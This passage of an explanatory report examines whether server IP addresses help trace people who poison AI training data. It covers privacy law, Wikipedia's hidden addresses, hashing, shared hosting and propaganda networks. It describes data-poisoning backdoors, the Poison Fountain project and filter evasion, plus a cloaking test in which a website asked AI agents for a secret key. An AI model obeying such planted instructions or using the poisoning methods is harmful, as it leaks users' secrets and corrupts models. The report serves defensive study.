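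The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its own position on 21 October 2026. According to *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, the Council would keep the existing definition of personal data but add an Article 25a on data in which codes replace names. As in EDPS v SRB, such data might be personal for the organisation that holds it but not for an independent recipient with no means reasonably likely to identify anyone.

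Critics expect this to weaken the law even though the definition stays the same. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, which draws on the campaign group noyb, reports that IP addresses would regularly fall outside the GDPR. It adds that another article would presume that AI companies have an overriding legitimate interest in processing personal data. If that article became law, a developer's right to keep server addresses would depend much less on whether those addresses count as personal data.

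None of this was law by late October 2026, and the European Parliament had not yet adopted a position. Marina Kaljurand, one of the members drafting that position, had said in July that the definition should not change (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*).

### How Wikipedia hid contributors' addresses

Wikipedia is the best evidence of what happens when a large site stops showing contributors' IP addresses. It used to publish the address of anyone who edited without logging in, and kept it permanently in the page's history. The software developers who proposed a change on the Wikimedia Foundation's task tracker thought this could expose editors to anything from embarrassment to prosecution by a repressive government. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Prepares for Increase in Threats to US Editors* adds that a visible address could help someone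 prepare a defamation suit.

Public IP addresses also had uses. From 2014, an automated Twitter account posted Wikipedia edits made from the US Congress's network, so readers could see what people there were changing.

English Wikipedia switched to temporary accounts on 4 November 2025. When somebody edits without logging in, the software places a cookie in their browser and gives them a name such as ~2025-82295-62. Later edits from that browser appear under the same name, even if the IP address changes, until the cookie expires after 90 days or the user clears it. According to Wikipedia's temporary accounts page, the site stores the IP address behind each edit for 90 days. Addresses it published before the switch remain visible.

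Administrators who accept a set of rules can still see the stored addresses, as can specialist investigators and other editors with a special right. To get that right, an editor must request it and have at least six months' membership, 300 edits and activity in the past year. The Wikimedia Foundation's *We 4.8.3 cont'd Post-TA enwiki Sentiment Survey* counted about 780 people with access on English Wikipedia. They may say publicly that two accounts share an address if there is a good reason, but they generally may not publish the address.

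The Foundation measured the effect on smaller wikis before the English switch. For the Wikimedia Foundation's *Investigate the overall effects of the Temp Accounts minor pilot deployment*, analysts compared the 90 days before and after the first introduction in 2024 with the same periods in earlier years. The Wikimedia Foundation's *[Request] Analyzing the roll-out of temp accounts on major pilots* repeated the comparison on 18 larger wikis in 2025, with 30-day periods. The only significant change in either study was in the share of blocks that administrators placed on IP addresses instead of accounts:

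| Wikis | Year | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pilot wikis | 2022, for comparison | 28.7% | 38.1% |
| First pilot wikis | 2024, accounts introduced | 35.3% | 7.6% |
| 18 larger wikis | 2024, for comparison | 37.8% | 32.6% |
| 18 larger wikis | 2025, accounts introduced | 46.3% | 20.4% |

After subtracting the change in the comparison year, the fall was about 37 percentage points on the first wikis and 21 on the larger ones. Administrators blocked temporary accounts instead. The total number of blocks and the share of logged-out edits that other editors reversed did not change significantly. Half of the 18 wikis had given nobody the special right, which the analyst took as a sign that few people outside the administrators needed the addresses.

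The Wikimedia Foundation's *Follow-up investigation of temporary accounts deployment on large wikis* found similar results on English and Spanish Wikipedia and two other large projects, with no significant change in the number of edits or blocks. It gave no figure for reversed edits.

These results are encouraging, but they do not prove that anti-vandalism work was unaffected. The rate of reversals, though steady, does not count vandalism that everybody missed, and the analysts did not measure how long each case took. Volunteers on English Wikipedia complained that checking edits had become slower. The Foundation investigated this in the Wikimedia Foundation's *[Epic] Estimating TA's potential impact on patrolling times*, but the task page gives no result. In April 2026 the Foundation also collected 676 survey responses from editors who deal with temporary accounts, and circulated the report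 only internally.

There is some reason to believe the volunteers. A person who clears their cookies can get several accounts in a day. The Wikimedia Foundation acknowledged that clusters of such accounts create "significant overhead for anti-vandalism work". The software limits each IP address to six new accounts in 24 hours, and the Foundation planned to tighten the limits.

A training-data provider has lost more information than Wikipedia's administrators have. If it suspects somebody of timing edits to appear in a snapshot, it can still see which edits came from one temporary account, but it can no longer see for itself whether twenty accounts used the same address. Any logged-in Wikipedia editor can turn on a feature that hints at this by showing approximately how many temporary accounts are active on the same range of addresses, without revealing the range. But Wikipedia deletes the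 stored addresses after 90 days, while developers may use a snapshot for years. If a provider discovers suspicious edits a year later, nobody will be able to check the addresses.

### Removing addresses from the text

Many forum posts and pasted server logs contain IP addresses, as do old Wikipedia discussions, where they appear in place of signatures. Makers of training corpora often remove them. FineWeb's makers searched for text that looked like IP addresses and replaced any in public ranges with one of a few addresses that did not respond when they built the corpus. The makers of the first version of Dolma replaced IP addresses, emails and phone numbers with markers, and discarded web pages that contained more than five such details.

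Removing IP addresses from page text protects contributors whose addresses a site has printed, because the model is never trained on them. It doesn't hide the server's address, which is in the metadata. A reader can still trace FineWeb's entries back to the crawl records and look it up there. A corpus maker could instead delete all the metadata and leave the text alone, but this would stop users from checking domains and leave every printed contributor address in place.

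Removing addresses from text also has a small effect on the search for poison. Hu and colleagues taught their models a command containing a web address. If an attacker used a numerical IP address instead, replacing it would disable the command, but would also destroy a recurring string that might have helped a provider find the other poisoned documents. FineWeb's few substitute addresses recur in thousands of unrelated documents and could look like a trigger to anyone who did not know where they came from. The pattern search can also mistake a software version such as 8.4.12.1 for an IP address, because the two have the same form.

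### Hiding the names of domain owners

Until 2018, a public directory called WHOIS usually listed the name, postal address, email and phone number of whoever had registered a domain. Some owners paid a proxy service to appear in their place. In May 2018, days before the GDPR took effect, ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, allowed domain registration companies to hide these personal details. Many did so for customers worldwide. The directory normally still shows the registration company, the registration and expiry dates, and the domain's DNS servers.

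Investigators lost a convenient way to connect sites. Someone who registered a hundred domains often gave the same email address each time, so investigators could search for that address and find the rest, even when the owner's name was false. The change also made it harder to warn the owner of a hacked site. Investigators have complained about both problems ever since, but their complaints do not show how many more malicious networks they would otherwise have found.

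The published work on poisoned data and propaganda relied little on owners' names. Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed hands by checking the date of the last purchase. VIGINUM connected sites through registration times and identified TigerWeb from logos and email addresses on archived pages. These examples somewhat overstate the case for privacy, because an investigation that failed for lack of an owner's name would probably never be published.

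The EU has since tried to give investigators a regulated way to get the hidden details. Under NIS2, a cybersecurity directive that member states had to apply from October 2024, companies that register domains must keep accurate names and contact details. They must publish any non-personal data and reply within 72 hours to lawful, justified requests from "legitimate access seekers". The directive's examples include public authorities and incident-response teams. A training-data provider might also qualify, but it would have to justify its requests, so the procedure suits investigating one suspicious group rather than searching 37 million domains.

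### Why a plain hash gives little protection

A provider might try to link sites without keeping their server addresses by replacing each address with a code. Carlini and colleagues did this with visitors to the expired domains they bought, logging a hash of each visitor's IP address instead of the address itself. They only needed to know whether two requests came from the same address, which they could tell by comparing hashes. For the CC3M dataset, they narrowed 2,401 visiting addresses per month to the 64 that behaved like downloads.

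Hashing the addresses removed useful information even in this simple task. Some visitors paused a download and resumed it hours later from a different address. The team could not tell from the hashes whether the new address was next to the old one, and they assumed that every download came from a single address.

A hash of a file is hard to reverse because there is no practical limit to the number of possible files. An address in the older and still common IPv4 format has only 32 binary digits, so there are

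2^32 = 4,294,967,296

possible addresses. Someone with a list of hashed addresses can hash every one of these and look for matches. At a billion guesses a second, this takes 4.3 seconds, and a single modern graphics card can work faster than that. With 32 bytes for each hash and 4 for each address, the complete table would take up about 155 gigabytes and would work on every list made with the same function.

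Adding a random string before hashing does not help if the string is public, because the attacker can repeat the 4.3-second calculation with the string included. The newer IPv6 format has far too many addresses to try them all, but that hardly protects servers, since an attacker can look up the addresses of known sites in DNS and hash only those.

### What a keyed hash hides

A keyed hash mixes the address with a long secret number, called the key. Without the key, nobody can test guesses, so the table of 4.3 billion hashes becomes useless. The same address still gives the same code, so a provider can see that two sites share a server. But 178.21.15.41 and 178.21.15.42, two of the addresses VIGINUM linked, would produce codes with no visible relation. The provider wouldn't see that the addresses are consecutive, and could link the sites on one server to those on the other only through icons,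 templates or registration times.

A keyed hash works well for visitors and contributors. Carlini and colleagues describe their logging server but do not say whether they used a key. With one, they could have counted downloads in the same way, then destroyed the key so that nobody could reverse the hashes in the log.

Replacing IP addresses with codes works much less well for servers, because the table must also contain the names of the sites for the provider to act on it. In the teacher's case, an old table would show the same code beside the blog and the piano site, which is enough to reveal who writes the blog. Anyone who also wanted the IP address could look up the piano site in DNS, provided that it has not moved. The provider wants to know which sites share a server, which is what the teacher wants to hide.

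Under EDPS v SRB, a provider that shares a coded table might claim that the table is not personal data for a recipient without the key. That claim would be reasonable for a log of visitors, but it seems much weaker for a list of hosts, because the recipient can use site names and DNS to identify the hosts without the key.

### Other ways to keep less

A provider could keep only the first three of an address's four numbers, which leaves a range of 256 addresses. All four addresses that VIGINUM found in the Pravda network begin with 178.21.15, so this would have put the first 46 sites in one range, along with any other customers there. The shortened addresses would no longer show which sites shared a machine. The provider would have to count the sites at each full address before shortening it, or it could not tell a private server from shared hosting. The teacher gains little if no other address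 in the range hosts a website, because her two sites would then be the only ones there.

Keeping only the AS number hides much more. The number would show that a site used Reg.ru's network, AS49352, but not which of the company's servers delivered it.

Prefix-preserving anonymisation is a more elaborate method that network researchers use to share traffic logs. It uses a secret key to replace each address with a code of the same length. If two addresses share exactly their first k binary digits, so do their codes. For example, 178.21.15.41 and 178.21.15.42 end in 00101001 and 00101010 in binary, so the full addresses share their first 30 digits, and their codes would too. The provider can therefore see which servers have neighbouring addresses and how close those addresses are.

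That precision also makes the codes easier to break. An outsider who learns from DNS which code stands for 178.21.15.41 also learns that the other code's address has the same first 30 binary digits and a different 31st, so it must be either 178.21.15.42 or 178.21.15.43. A table with millions of named sites would give an outsider millions of such starting points.

The table compares what a provider could still do under each method if it kept no other information about the address. In practice, the provider could look up the AS before coding the address and store the AS separately. Icons, templates and registration times remain available in every case.

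| What the provider keeps | Recognise the same server | Recognise a neighbouring server | Identify the AS | Check for an address that investigators have published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full address | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plain hash | Yes | After reversing the hash | After reversing the hash | Yes |
| Keyed hash | Yes | No | No | With the key |
| First three numbers | No | Roughly | Usually | Only its range |
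| AS number | No | No | Yes | Only its AS |
| Prefix-preserving code | Yes | Yes | No | With the key |
| Full address for 90 days | For 90 days | For 90 days | For 90 days | For 90 days |
| Full address with restricted access | Authorised staff | Authorised staff | Authorised staff | Authorised staff |

Short retention limits the history, which is the main source of harm to the teacher. Once the provider deletes the records from before her move, its table no longer connects her to the blog. However, deletion also removes evidence like TigerWeb's address from 2015. A provider could reduce this loss by exempting servers on which a reviewer has found poison. DFRLab did not need a history of all other servers to discover new domains at an address VIGINUM had published.

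Restricted access, as on Wikipedia, lets a few people carry out every step of an inquiry. A provider can log their searches and require a reason for each. But outsiders cannot check a claim that two sites shared a server, and a court order or a break-in could still expose the whole table. Both methods also work better for a laboratory with its own crawler than for a user of Common Crawl, because Common Crawl's records remain public no matter what the user deletes.

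A provider could also work out which sites share a server, keep the result only for servers with at least five domains, and delete the rest. This would remove the teacher's two sites from the table but keep the five Pravda sites for Western readers. An operator who knew the rule could stay out of the table by putting at most four domains on each server, but would then need at least 49 servers for 193 domains.

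The rule would not protect everyone who needs protection. A human rights group that hosts a dozen dissidents' blogs on one machine would have more than five domains there, and its sites might also share a template and an icon. The provider would have to delete the list of these sites as soon as a reviewer found nothing wrong with them, but the reviewer would already have seen it.

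## Whether a server's IP address leads to the poisoner

Server addresses don't reliably lead to the people who plant poison, which makes keeping them harder to justify. To trace a poisoner from an address, an investigator has to assume that the address identifies one machine, that one operator controls everything on that machine, and that this operator wrote or chose the text. These assumptions roughly held for the Pravda sites that VIGINUM traced, but at least one of them is false for most of the web.

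### Many sites at one address

CDNs commonly use a technique called anycast, in which machines in many cities share one IP address and the network sends each visitor to one of them. The address in a crawl record then does not identify even the CDN machine that delivered the page.

Even an address that belongs to one machine may serve many unrelated sites. In *On IP Addresses as Identifiers of Internet Users and Services*, Habib, Singanamalla and colleagues used public DNS records for names ending in .com, .net and .org to count the domains at each address. In February 2025, only 0.2% of these domains had an address to themselves. Fifty addresses served 55% of the domains, and a thousand served 72%. This concentration has grown, with the share of addresses needed to serve 80% of the domains falling from 0.9% in 2015 to 0.2% in 2024.

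Parked domains, which have an owner but no real site, account for part of this address sharing. A single Google address hosted more than 43 million of them. A crawler would find little text on these domains, so counting them overstates the problem for someone building a corpus. But popular sites share addresses too, and only 9% of the million most popular domains had an address to themselves.

One of the four researchers works for Cloudflare, and another used to. Blocking by IP address has harmed the company. A third researcher works for Censys, which collects data about internet services. But the DNS records are public, so others can check the counts.

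The test behind the 0.2% figure is also stricter than tracing requires. The five Pravda sites for Western readers would fail it because they shared an address with each other. An investigator only needs an address with few enough domains to examine, and many addresses qualify. The thousand busiest addresses serve 72% of the domains and the five million busiest serve 99%, so about 27% of the domains are spread over nearly five million addresses. The paper's percentages imply a total of about 380 million domains, which puts roughly 20 at each of these addresses on average. A shared address is a useful clue when it serves that few sites, but not when it serves nine million.

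### What blocking one address removes

Suppose n domains share an IP address and only one is poisoned. A provider that finds the poisoned site and drops every page from that address also loses n − 1 innocent domains. The table shows this loss for two companies that let customers build websites, using the counts by Habib and colleagues.

| Address | Domains sharing it | Innocent domains lost |
|---|---|---|
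| Median Squarespace address | 3 | 2 |
| Median Wix address | 4 | 3 |
| Busiest Wix address | 5,552,351 | 5,552,350 |
| Busiest Squarespace address | 9,780,432 | 9,780,431 |

A provider that blocks a poisoned site's address will probably block many other sites too, because most sites are at crowded addresses. PPC Land, a news site about online advertising, inferred from the medians that blocking a Wix address would probably affect almost nothing, which is true of an address picked at random.

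An invented company shows the difference. It has 1,000 addresses, of which 999 serve three domains each and one serves nine million. The median is three, yet 99.97% of the company's sites are at the crowded address. If address i serves n(i) domains, the average number of other domains that share an address with a randomly chosen site is

Σ n(i)[n(i) − 1] / Σ n(i),

which here is just under nine million.

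Blocking an address can also remove many pages. Common Crawl's monthly archive holds about two billion pages from 37.1 million domains, an average of 54 per domain. If the archive included a tenth of the sites at Squarespace's busiest address, a provider that blocked that address to exclude one site could lose about 53 million pages, or 2.6% of the crawl.

Blocking a single address might not even work. Squarespace's four busiest addresses each serve about 9.7 million domains, which suggests that most of these sites use all four. If the crawler picked one of the four at random for each page, the block would remove about 13 million pages and still let through three-quarters of the poisoned ones.

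### The Spanish football blocks

Spanish internet companies have tried blocking IP addresses on a large scale. A Barcelona court ruled in December 2024 that LaLiga, the football league, could give them lists of addresses it linked to pirate broadcasts. According to Tech Times' *Spain's Parliament Votes to Rein In LaLiga's Mass IP Blockades* (2026), the league can update the lists during a match without returning to a judge.

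OONI's *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain* documents that the internet companies have regularly blocked addresses during matches since February 2025. OONI, which measures internet censorship, tested 9.2 million domains over six months. OONI (2026) reports in its announcement that 554,510 of them, about 6%, were unreachable at some point during matches. Blocking 4 to 20 addresses within an hour typically cut off more than 400,000 domains, an average of at least 20,000 per address.

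Most of this damage came from blocking content delivery network (CDN) addresses. *Mii de site-uri din Spania dispar de pe internet*, a Mediafax news report in Romanian on OONI's data, attributes about 30% of the blocked addresses but 90% of the affected domains to Cloudflare. The affected sites included Amnesty International and Hugging Face, where developers share models and datasets. Tech Times reports that the blocks also affected an app that a family used to locate a relative with dementia. Van der Sar's *Movistar Blocks Its Own Support Forum Under LaLiga Anti-Piracy Order* describes the blocking of the customer forum of Movistar, an internet provider whose parent company's television business had helped the league obtain the court order.

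The league also has a reasonable complaint. Its president told the Associated Press that more than 35% of the piracy of its matches in Spain runs through Cloudflare, despite thousands of formal notices, and accused the company of using its other customers as a "digital shield" for pirates (*Spanish soccer league battles Cloudflare over piracy*, 2026). Cloudflare denies wrongdoing and says the league has shown no interest in working with it. A Spanish parliamentary commission voted in April 2026 to rein in the blocks, but Camiña reported in September that they had resumed with the new season (*¿Tienes problemas de conexión cuando hay partido?*, 2026).

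A CDN would protect a poisoner as it does a pirate. But a training-data provider is in a much better position than the Spanish internet companies. Leaving a site out of a corpus does not take it offline, and the provider knows every page's full URL, so it can delete the poisoned pages and keep others at the same IP address. IP addresses are therefore useful to it only for finding related sites.

An investigator should also record when such an address was in use, because it can later pass to someone else. In June 2025, Italy's anti-piracy system was blocking 10,918 IP addresses, Prado reports on the blog of Europe's internet address registry. The blocks last almost indefinitely, so when a hosting company gives a freed address to a new customer, that customer inherits the block. A provider that monitored an address VIGINUM published in 2024 would need to check that it had not passed to an unrelated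 customer.

### How Doppelgänger hid its servers

Shared addresses can hide an operator by accident, but some operators hide deliberately. Doppelgänger, one of the Russian operations that DFRLab looked for in Common Crawl, publishes false articles on copies of news sites such as *Der Spiegel* and *The Guardian*.

DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026) examined 48 of the operation's domains and found them at 34 IP addresses. Many of the addresses belonged to Cloudflare, and others to large cloud companies, mainly Google. The domains were not concentrated in Russian networks, and the operators had used several registrars and hidden their names for almost every domain. DomainTools sells domain and DNS data to investigators, so it has a commercial interest in showing what such data can reveal.

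DomainTools takes the 34 addresses as a sign that the operators spread their sites over many servers. This is doubtful, because a Cloudflare address gives no information about the server behind it, so the sites behind Cloudflare could all be on one machine or on twenty. DomainTools also treats the lack of Russian servers as a deliberate attempt to avoid attribution. That is plausible for an operation that had already lost domains to seizures, but an operator with no Russian connection would also have no Russian servers.

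The domain names connected the sites better than the addresses did. After losing rrn.media, the operators continued at rrn.so and made similar switches with other names. They also registered domains in bursts, in mid-2022 and September 2024. DomainTools says shared name servers (the machines that answer DNS queries for a domain) are probably a stronger link than shared addresses, but it does not report finding any. Unrelated customers of a large DNS company often share name servers too.

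An earlier investigation found a very different set of servers. For Qurium's *Exposing The Evil Empire of Doppelganger Disinformation* (2024), the digital rights group followed the links that the operation spread on Twitter. A reader who clicked one passed through a chain of sites:

1. A disposable domain, which appeared in the post, sent the reader onwards.
2. An intermediate domain passed the reader to a tracking program. There were about 50 of these for every 1,000 disposable ones.
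3. The tracking program checked the reader's location and sent suitable readers to the fake newspaper.
4. The fake newspaper, behind Cloudflare, showed the article.

The disposable domains were easy to group because a new network operator called TNSecurity served hundreds of them from one address, 185.172.128.161. TNSecurity belonged to a cluster of about 20 autonomous systems, many of them recently created, that passed blocks of addresses to one another. One block of 256 addresses moved through three operators within a few months in early 2024. An analyst who looked up the block's autonomous system a few months late would have named the wrong company. Aeza, the hosting company at the centre of the cluster, also published false locations for its addresses.

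The Record's *Russian disinformation network's infrastructure is spread across Europe, report says* describes more than 300 address blocks as Doppelgänger's own. But Qurium's count covers the whole cluster, which also served phishing sites and malware, so an address in it would be weak evidence of propaganda.

DomainTools says that the operation does not rely on hosts that shelter criminals, while Qurium found it using several. Both could be right, because DomainTools studied mainly the sites that published articles, and Qurium's evidence came largely from the domains that led readers to those sites. This division is unfortunate for a training-data provider, because the servers that an investigator could group delivered redirects with no article text, while the text that might enter a corpus came from behind Cloudflare.

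The operators of the Pravda network, by contrast, left their sites linked on a few neighbouring servers. An operator can defeat VIGINUM's search of neighbouring addresses by setting the server to answer only the CDN. The Pravda servers were traceable because their operators had not bothered to hide them. A careful attacker could easily do so, since a CDN costs a small site little or nothing.

### When the server belongs to the victim

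Even a perfect record of servers would not show who wrote a comment on the gardening site or edited a Wikipedia article. If a page is hosted by a website builder such as Squarespace, the server's IP address leads to the company, and only the company knows which customer wrote the page.

A site that logs its contributors' addresses can trace a contribution past the server, but the contributor's address may be just as misleading. Mobile networks and other internet providers often put many customers behind one address. Habib and colleagues examined a day of Cloudflare's traffic and found at least two different browser signatures at 44% of visitors' addresses. One address had more than 7,000. One household may use several browsers, so the number of signatures isn't the number of people, but blocking that address would probably have affected many people.

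One person can also use many addresses. Proxy services pass their customers' traffic through household and mobile connections, so a website records the addresses of those connections instead of the customer's. Qurium's *Proxy.vn's hidden Tin-Roof datacenter fueling fake accounts* describes a Vietnamese service of this kind. In November 2025, somebody used it to flood iStories, a Russian investigative news site, with traffic from more than 30,000 addresses. Qurium traced the service to a tin-roofed warehouse, where its operators had gathered hundreds of household and mobile connections.

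That attack was meant to overload a website, and nobody has shown that customers used the service to plant training data. But at the rates Graf and colleagues measured, an attacker would need to post only about 6,300 comments to get 250 into a corpus. With 30,000 addresses, the attacker could post each comment from a different one. A limit on comments per address would not stop this, and the logged addresses would lead to thousands of Vietnamese households.

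Qurium eventually named two men as the operators of the proxy service, but only after a forensic investigation. Knowing who rented out the connections does not identify the customer who ordered the attack.

### An address as one clue among several

People who favour tracing servers can accept nearly all of this. They claim only that an address helps to group sites, and a group is useful even if nobody ever learns who runs it. Where an address is too widely shared to help, the analyst can rely on other features, as with the Southvale site.

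For example, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue searched for substitutes for RT and Sputnik, two Russian state outlets that the EU banned in 2022. Smith, Pamment and colleagues (2026) describe the search in *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations*, a report for NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence and its Ukrainian counterpart. The institute's analysts began with new domains that RT promoted on social media. They compared registration dates, server addresses, name servers and Google Analytics codes, and added a domain to the network only if at least two technical features matched. Some of the new domains used RT's own name servers.

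Counting matches is reliable only if the features are unusual. A feature's value as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common it is among the operation's sites than among unrelated ones. Multiplying the initial odds that a site belongs to the operation by this ratio gives the new odds. If one site in 10,001 belongs to the operation, the initial odds are 1 to 10,000. If 20% of the operation's sites use a particular private name server and only one unrelated site in a million does, the ratio is 200,000, and the odds for a site that uses it become 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%. If half of the operation's sites use cheap shared hosting and half of unrelated small sites do too, the ratio is 1 and the match doesn't change the odds.

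Smith and colleagues also discuss fondfbr.ru, which shows how weak clues can look strong together. The site belongs to an organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner Group, and was the source of a false story about Ukraine deporting children to Spain. Its server address also hosts about 1,700 other sites, its registration hides the owner's name, and it uses free security certificates renewed about every 90 days. The researchers say that each of these features is common on harmless sites, but that together they increase confidence in a link to an influence operation.

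The increase must be small, because many small websites use cheap shared hosting, private registration and free certificates. These features also tend to occur together, so they are not three independent clues. Prigozhin's known connection to the organisation provides nearly all the evidence. An investigator who searched for sites by the technical features alone would find mostly hobbyists and small businesses.

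### From a group of sites to an operator

Naming an operator requires more kinds of evidence than grouping sites does. Smith and colleagues divide this evidence into technical, behavioural and contextual types. The table gives an example of each from their report and compares it with what a crawl can supply.

| Evidence | What it covers | Example | Available from a crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Traces such as domains, server addresses and advertising accounts | New domains used RT's name servers | Server addresses and codes in the HTML, but not name servers |
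| Behavioural | How people publish and spread material | A Russian news agency ran a story before the Telegram channel that was its supposed source | Copied text, but publication times only if the page gives them |
| Contextual | The content, its timing, its audience and who benefits | Repeated claims that corruption would lose Ukraine the war | The text, which somebody has to interpret |

The news agency was TASS, and the story falsely reported that Ukrainian and Georgian soldiers had attacked each other. At least 17 outlets carried it. Server addresses could not have exposed the impossible order of publication. A provider might also have missed it, because the crawl record shows only when a page was fetched, which can be days or months after publication.

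The framework adds a legal and ethical assessment of issues such as whether naming somebody is proportionate and whether it exposes private data or an investigator's sources. It also allows for answers of different precision, because an investigator may be able to name only the country where an operation is based, or may be able to name the organisation, or the individuals and the government they work for.

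Smith and colleagues recommend stating confidence in every attribution. They adopt a five-level scale: very low (0–19), low (20–39), moderate (40–59), high (60–79) and very high (80–100). Investigators need to say which scale they are using, because a score of 65 is "high" on this scale but "medium" on another that the report compares it with. The scores are analysts' judgements, so a score of 80 does not mean that four out of five such attributions have proved correct.

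Claims about the same sites can deserve very different scores. Suppose a provider finds the four news sites from the earlier example. It might reasonably give 90 to the claim that one operator manages all four, 50 to the claim that a particular web company does, and 10 to the claim that a government ordered the articles. The server address contributes mostly to the first score. VIGINUM was likewise much more certain that the Pravda sites shared infrastructure than of who was behind them.

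### Which poisoning server addresses can help to detect

Server addresses are most useful against an operator who spreads poisoned documents across many of their own domains and hosts those domains on a few machines with little else on them. If an attacker puts all 250 documents on a single domain, a provider has no other domains to group with it by address and needs only a record of that domain.

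A server's IP address can be of some help in tracing the buyer of a domain. A new address soon after a change of owner is weak evidence by itself, because most buyers move a site to their own host. But if twenty lapsed domains with no previous connection all move to the same small server, they probably have the same buyer. A provider that checked only domains would see them as unrelated because of their old links and separate histories.

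A site's current IP address is almost useless for finding the poisoner if the site is behind a CDN or on a large website builder. Older records can help, as they did with TigerWeb, but not if the attacker used a CDN from the start.

A server's IP address cannot identify who wrote a comment, edited a Wikipedia page or planted text on a hacked site. Nor can it identify the makers of Poison Fountain when other site owners choose to pass on its text, because the crawler records only the addresses of those owners' servers or CDNs.

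The method therefore works best against people who are not trying to avoid it. They may include many propaganda networks, which write for human readers and search engines and have had little reason to hide their servers from the makers of training data. They are much less likely to include someone who needs only a few hundred documents to plant a backdoor and expects others to look for those documents.

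## Whether crawlers are served the same pages as other visitors

Server owners can look up the IP address of a provider's crawler, just as the provider can look up theirs. An owner who recognises the crawler can refuse it or send it different text from what other visitors receive, a practice called cloaking. Opening a suspicious page in a browser won't expose cloaking, because the browser will receive the harmless version.

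The poisoned version is still in the crawl record, which stores what the crawler received. Cloaking therefore does not affect a text filter, but it misleads people who review live pages. A reviewer has to read the stored copy to know what a model would learn.

### How a site recognises a crawler

Most crawlers include a name in every request, such as GPTBot for one of OpenAI's. A site can also check whether the request comes from addresses that the crawler is known to use. A site can narrow down Common Crawl's addresses because the crawler ran from a single Amazon region in Northern Virginia, as Nagel confirmed in *Geographical location of the crawler* (2021). Common Crawl's archive does not record which address made each request, because different machines fetch and store the pages.

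A crawler that hides its name may still be identifiable from its behaviour. According to LWN, Iocaine, a program that feeds nonsense to crawlers, detects them by looking for known crawler names, requests for nonsense pages it has already generated, and supposed browsers that do not act like browsers.

Some site owners group crawlers by IP address, much as VIGINUM grouped propaganda sites. The owner of vulpinecitrus.info, who runs a small server, blocks the entire autonomous systems of Alibaba, Huawei and two other companies. The server also blocks any range of 256 addresses from which somebody has opened an Iocaine page in the past hour.

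Research on cloaking aimed at AI has concentrated on agents, which read pages to act on them. For *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski (2025) built a website that showed people ordinary documentation but asked AI agents for a secret key. He tested one coding agent with three models, and the attack worked every time. This was a small test on his own site, and no model was being trained, but the same methods of recognizing AI visitors would work on a training crawler. Zychlinski leaves a large-scale search for cloaked pages to future work, and nobody appears to have published one for training data.

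### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain came to public notice in January 2026. Site owners can pass crawlers' requests to its feed or add hidden links to it, and either way their readers see the usual site. According to Futurism, the project's website says that machine intelligence threatens the human species and that its makers want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An unnamed member told The Register that those involved work for major American AI companies, and argued that regulation cannot stop a technology already available worldwide. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) gives a milder aim, to draw attention to how vulnerable the models are.

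The project promises a "practically endless stream" of poison, and its supporters hope to deliver a terabyte a day by the end of 2026. There is little evidence that the project has wide reach. *Anti-AI in the Wild* found that the developer had written 54% of the posts in the project's Reddit community. Common Crawl captured the feed 14 times in six months, or about one page in 860 million if the archive grew by two billion pages a month. AI companies' own crawlers may have collected far more, but the companies do not publish what they fetch.

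Programmers were divided when atomic128 posted *Poison Fountain* to the forum Hacker News. One critic said basic measures such as entropy would easily detect the text. Another thought AI laboratories would treat it as free test data for their filters. A third warned site owners that relaying text from someone else's server means publishing whatever that server sends.

The critic who trusted basic measures seems to have been too confident. *Anti-AI in the Wild* collected 2,000 responses from the feed, and three people checked a sample of 322. They found a fabricated fact, a misused programming function, broken logic or a similar fault in 68%. Yet the text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb, so a perplexity filter would prefer it to real web pages. The team also ran the responses through its reconstructions of four public filtering pipelines:

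| Pipeline | Poison Fountain documents that passed | Unfiltered documents that passed |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 (code) | 93.6% | 95.0% |
| C4 (text) | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| FineWeb (text) | 13.0% | 8.7% |
| DCLM (text) | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The unfiltered web pages did badly partly because only 28% of them were in English. Most of the Poison Fountain text that failed broke a rule requiring most words to contain a letter. That rule removes genuine technical documentation even more often than it removes Poison Fountain text. The StarCoder2 result applies only if someone uploads the code to a public repository, since that pipeline does not read web pages. A laboratory's private filters may do better than any of these filters.

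Nobody appears to have measured Poison Fountain's effect on a model, and passing a filter doesn't show that it does damage. *Anti-AI in the Wild* trained no models. *Train in Vain* (2026) trained models on a different kind of poisoned code, which still works but is designed to make a dataset useless for training. Fine-tuning a small code model on data that was 1% poisoned left it about as good as it was before fine-tuning.

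The finding that 250 documents are enough for a backdoor does not apply to Poison Fountain either. As a commenter in atomic128's thread pointed out, the documents in that experiment all trained the model to give one response to one trigger, whereas Poison Fountain's errors are different every time. Its stated aim is general damage, which depends on the poisoned share of the data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* suggests that specialised systems in hospitals and banks may be at greater risk than the large chatbots, because they often use narrower datasets and have fewer checks.

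### Why grouping by server misses relayed text

The crawl record of a relayed page shows only the address of the volunteer's server or CDN, so a hundred volunteers would give a hundred unrelated addresses. Their sites would also share no icon, template or registration date.

They would share a source of text, but the provider could not find it by looking for identical copies, because 98% of the 2,000 responses were unique. Looser comparisons have a better chance. Anyone can collect thousands of samples from the public feed and train a classifier on them. The classifier would have to distinguish the samples from real documentation, which most of them resemble. It would also need frequent updates, since the developer announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026, and each took effect automatically on volunteers' sites.

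A provider could also look for text that does not fit the site it appears on, such as programming documentation among articles about compost. Some samples also look like real documents with altered details. One gives the Earth's mean radius as 7,381 kilometres instead of about 6,371, and another reports a baseball game involving the "Fort Worth Astros". If the generator works from real documents, a search for overlapping passages might match its output to the originals. No one seems to have tested any of these methods on relayed text.

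### Decoy pages that protect a website

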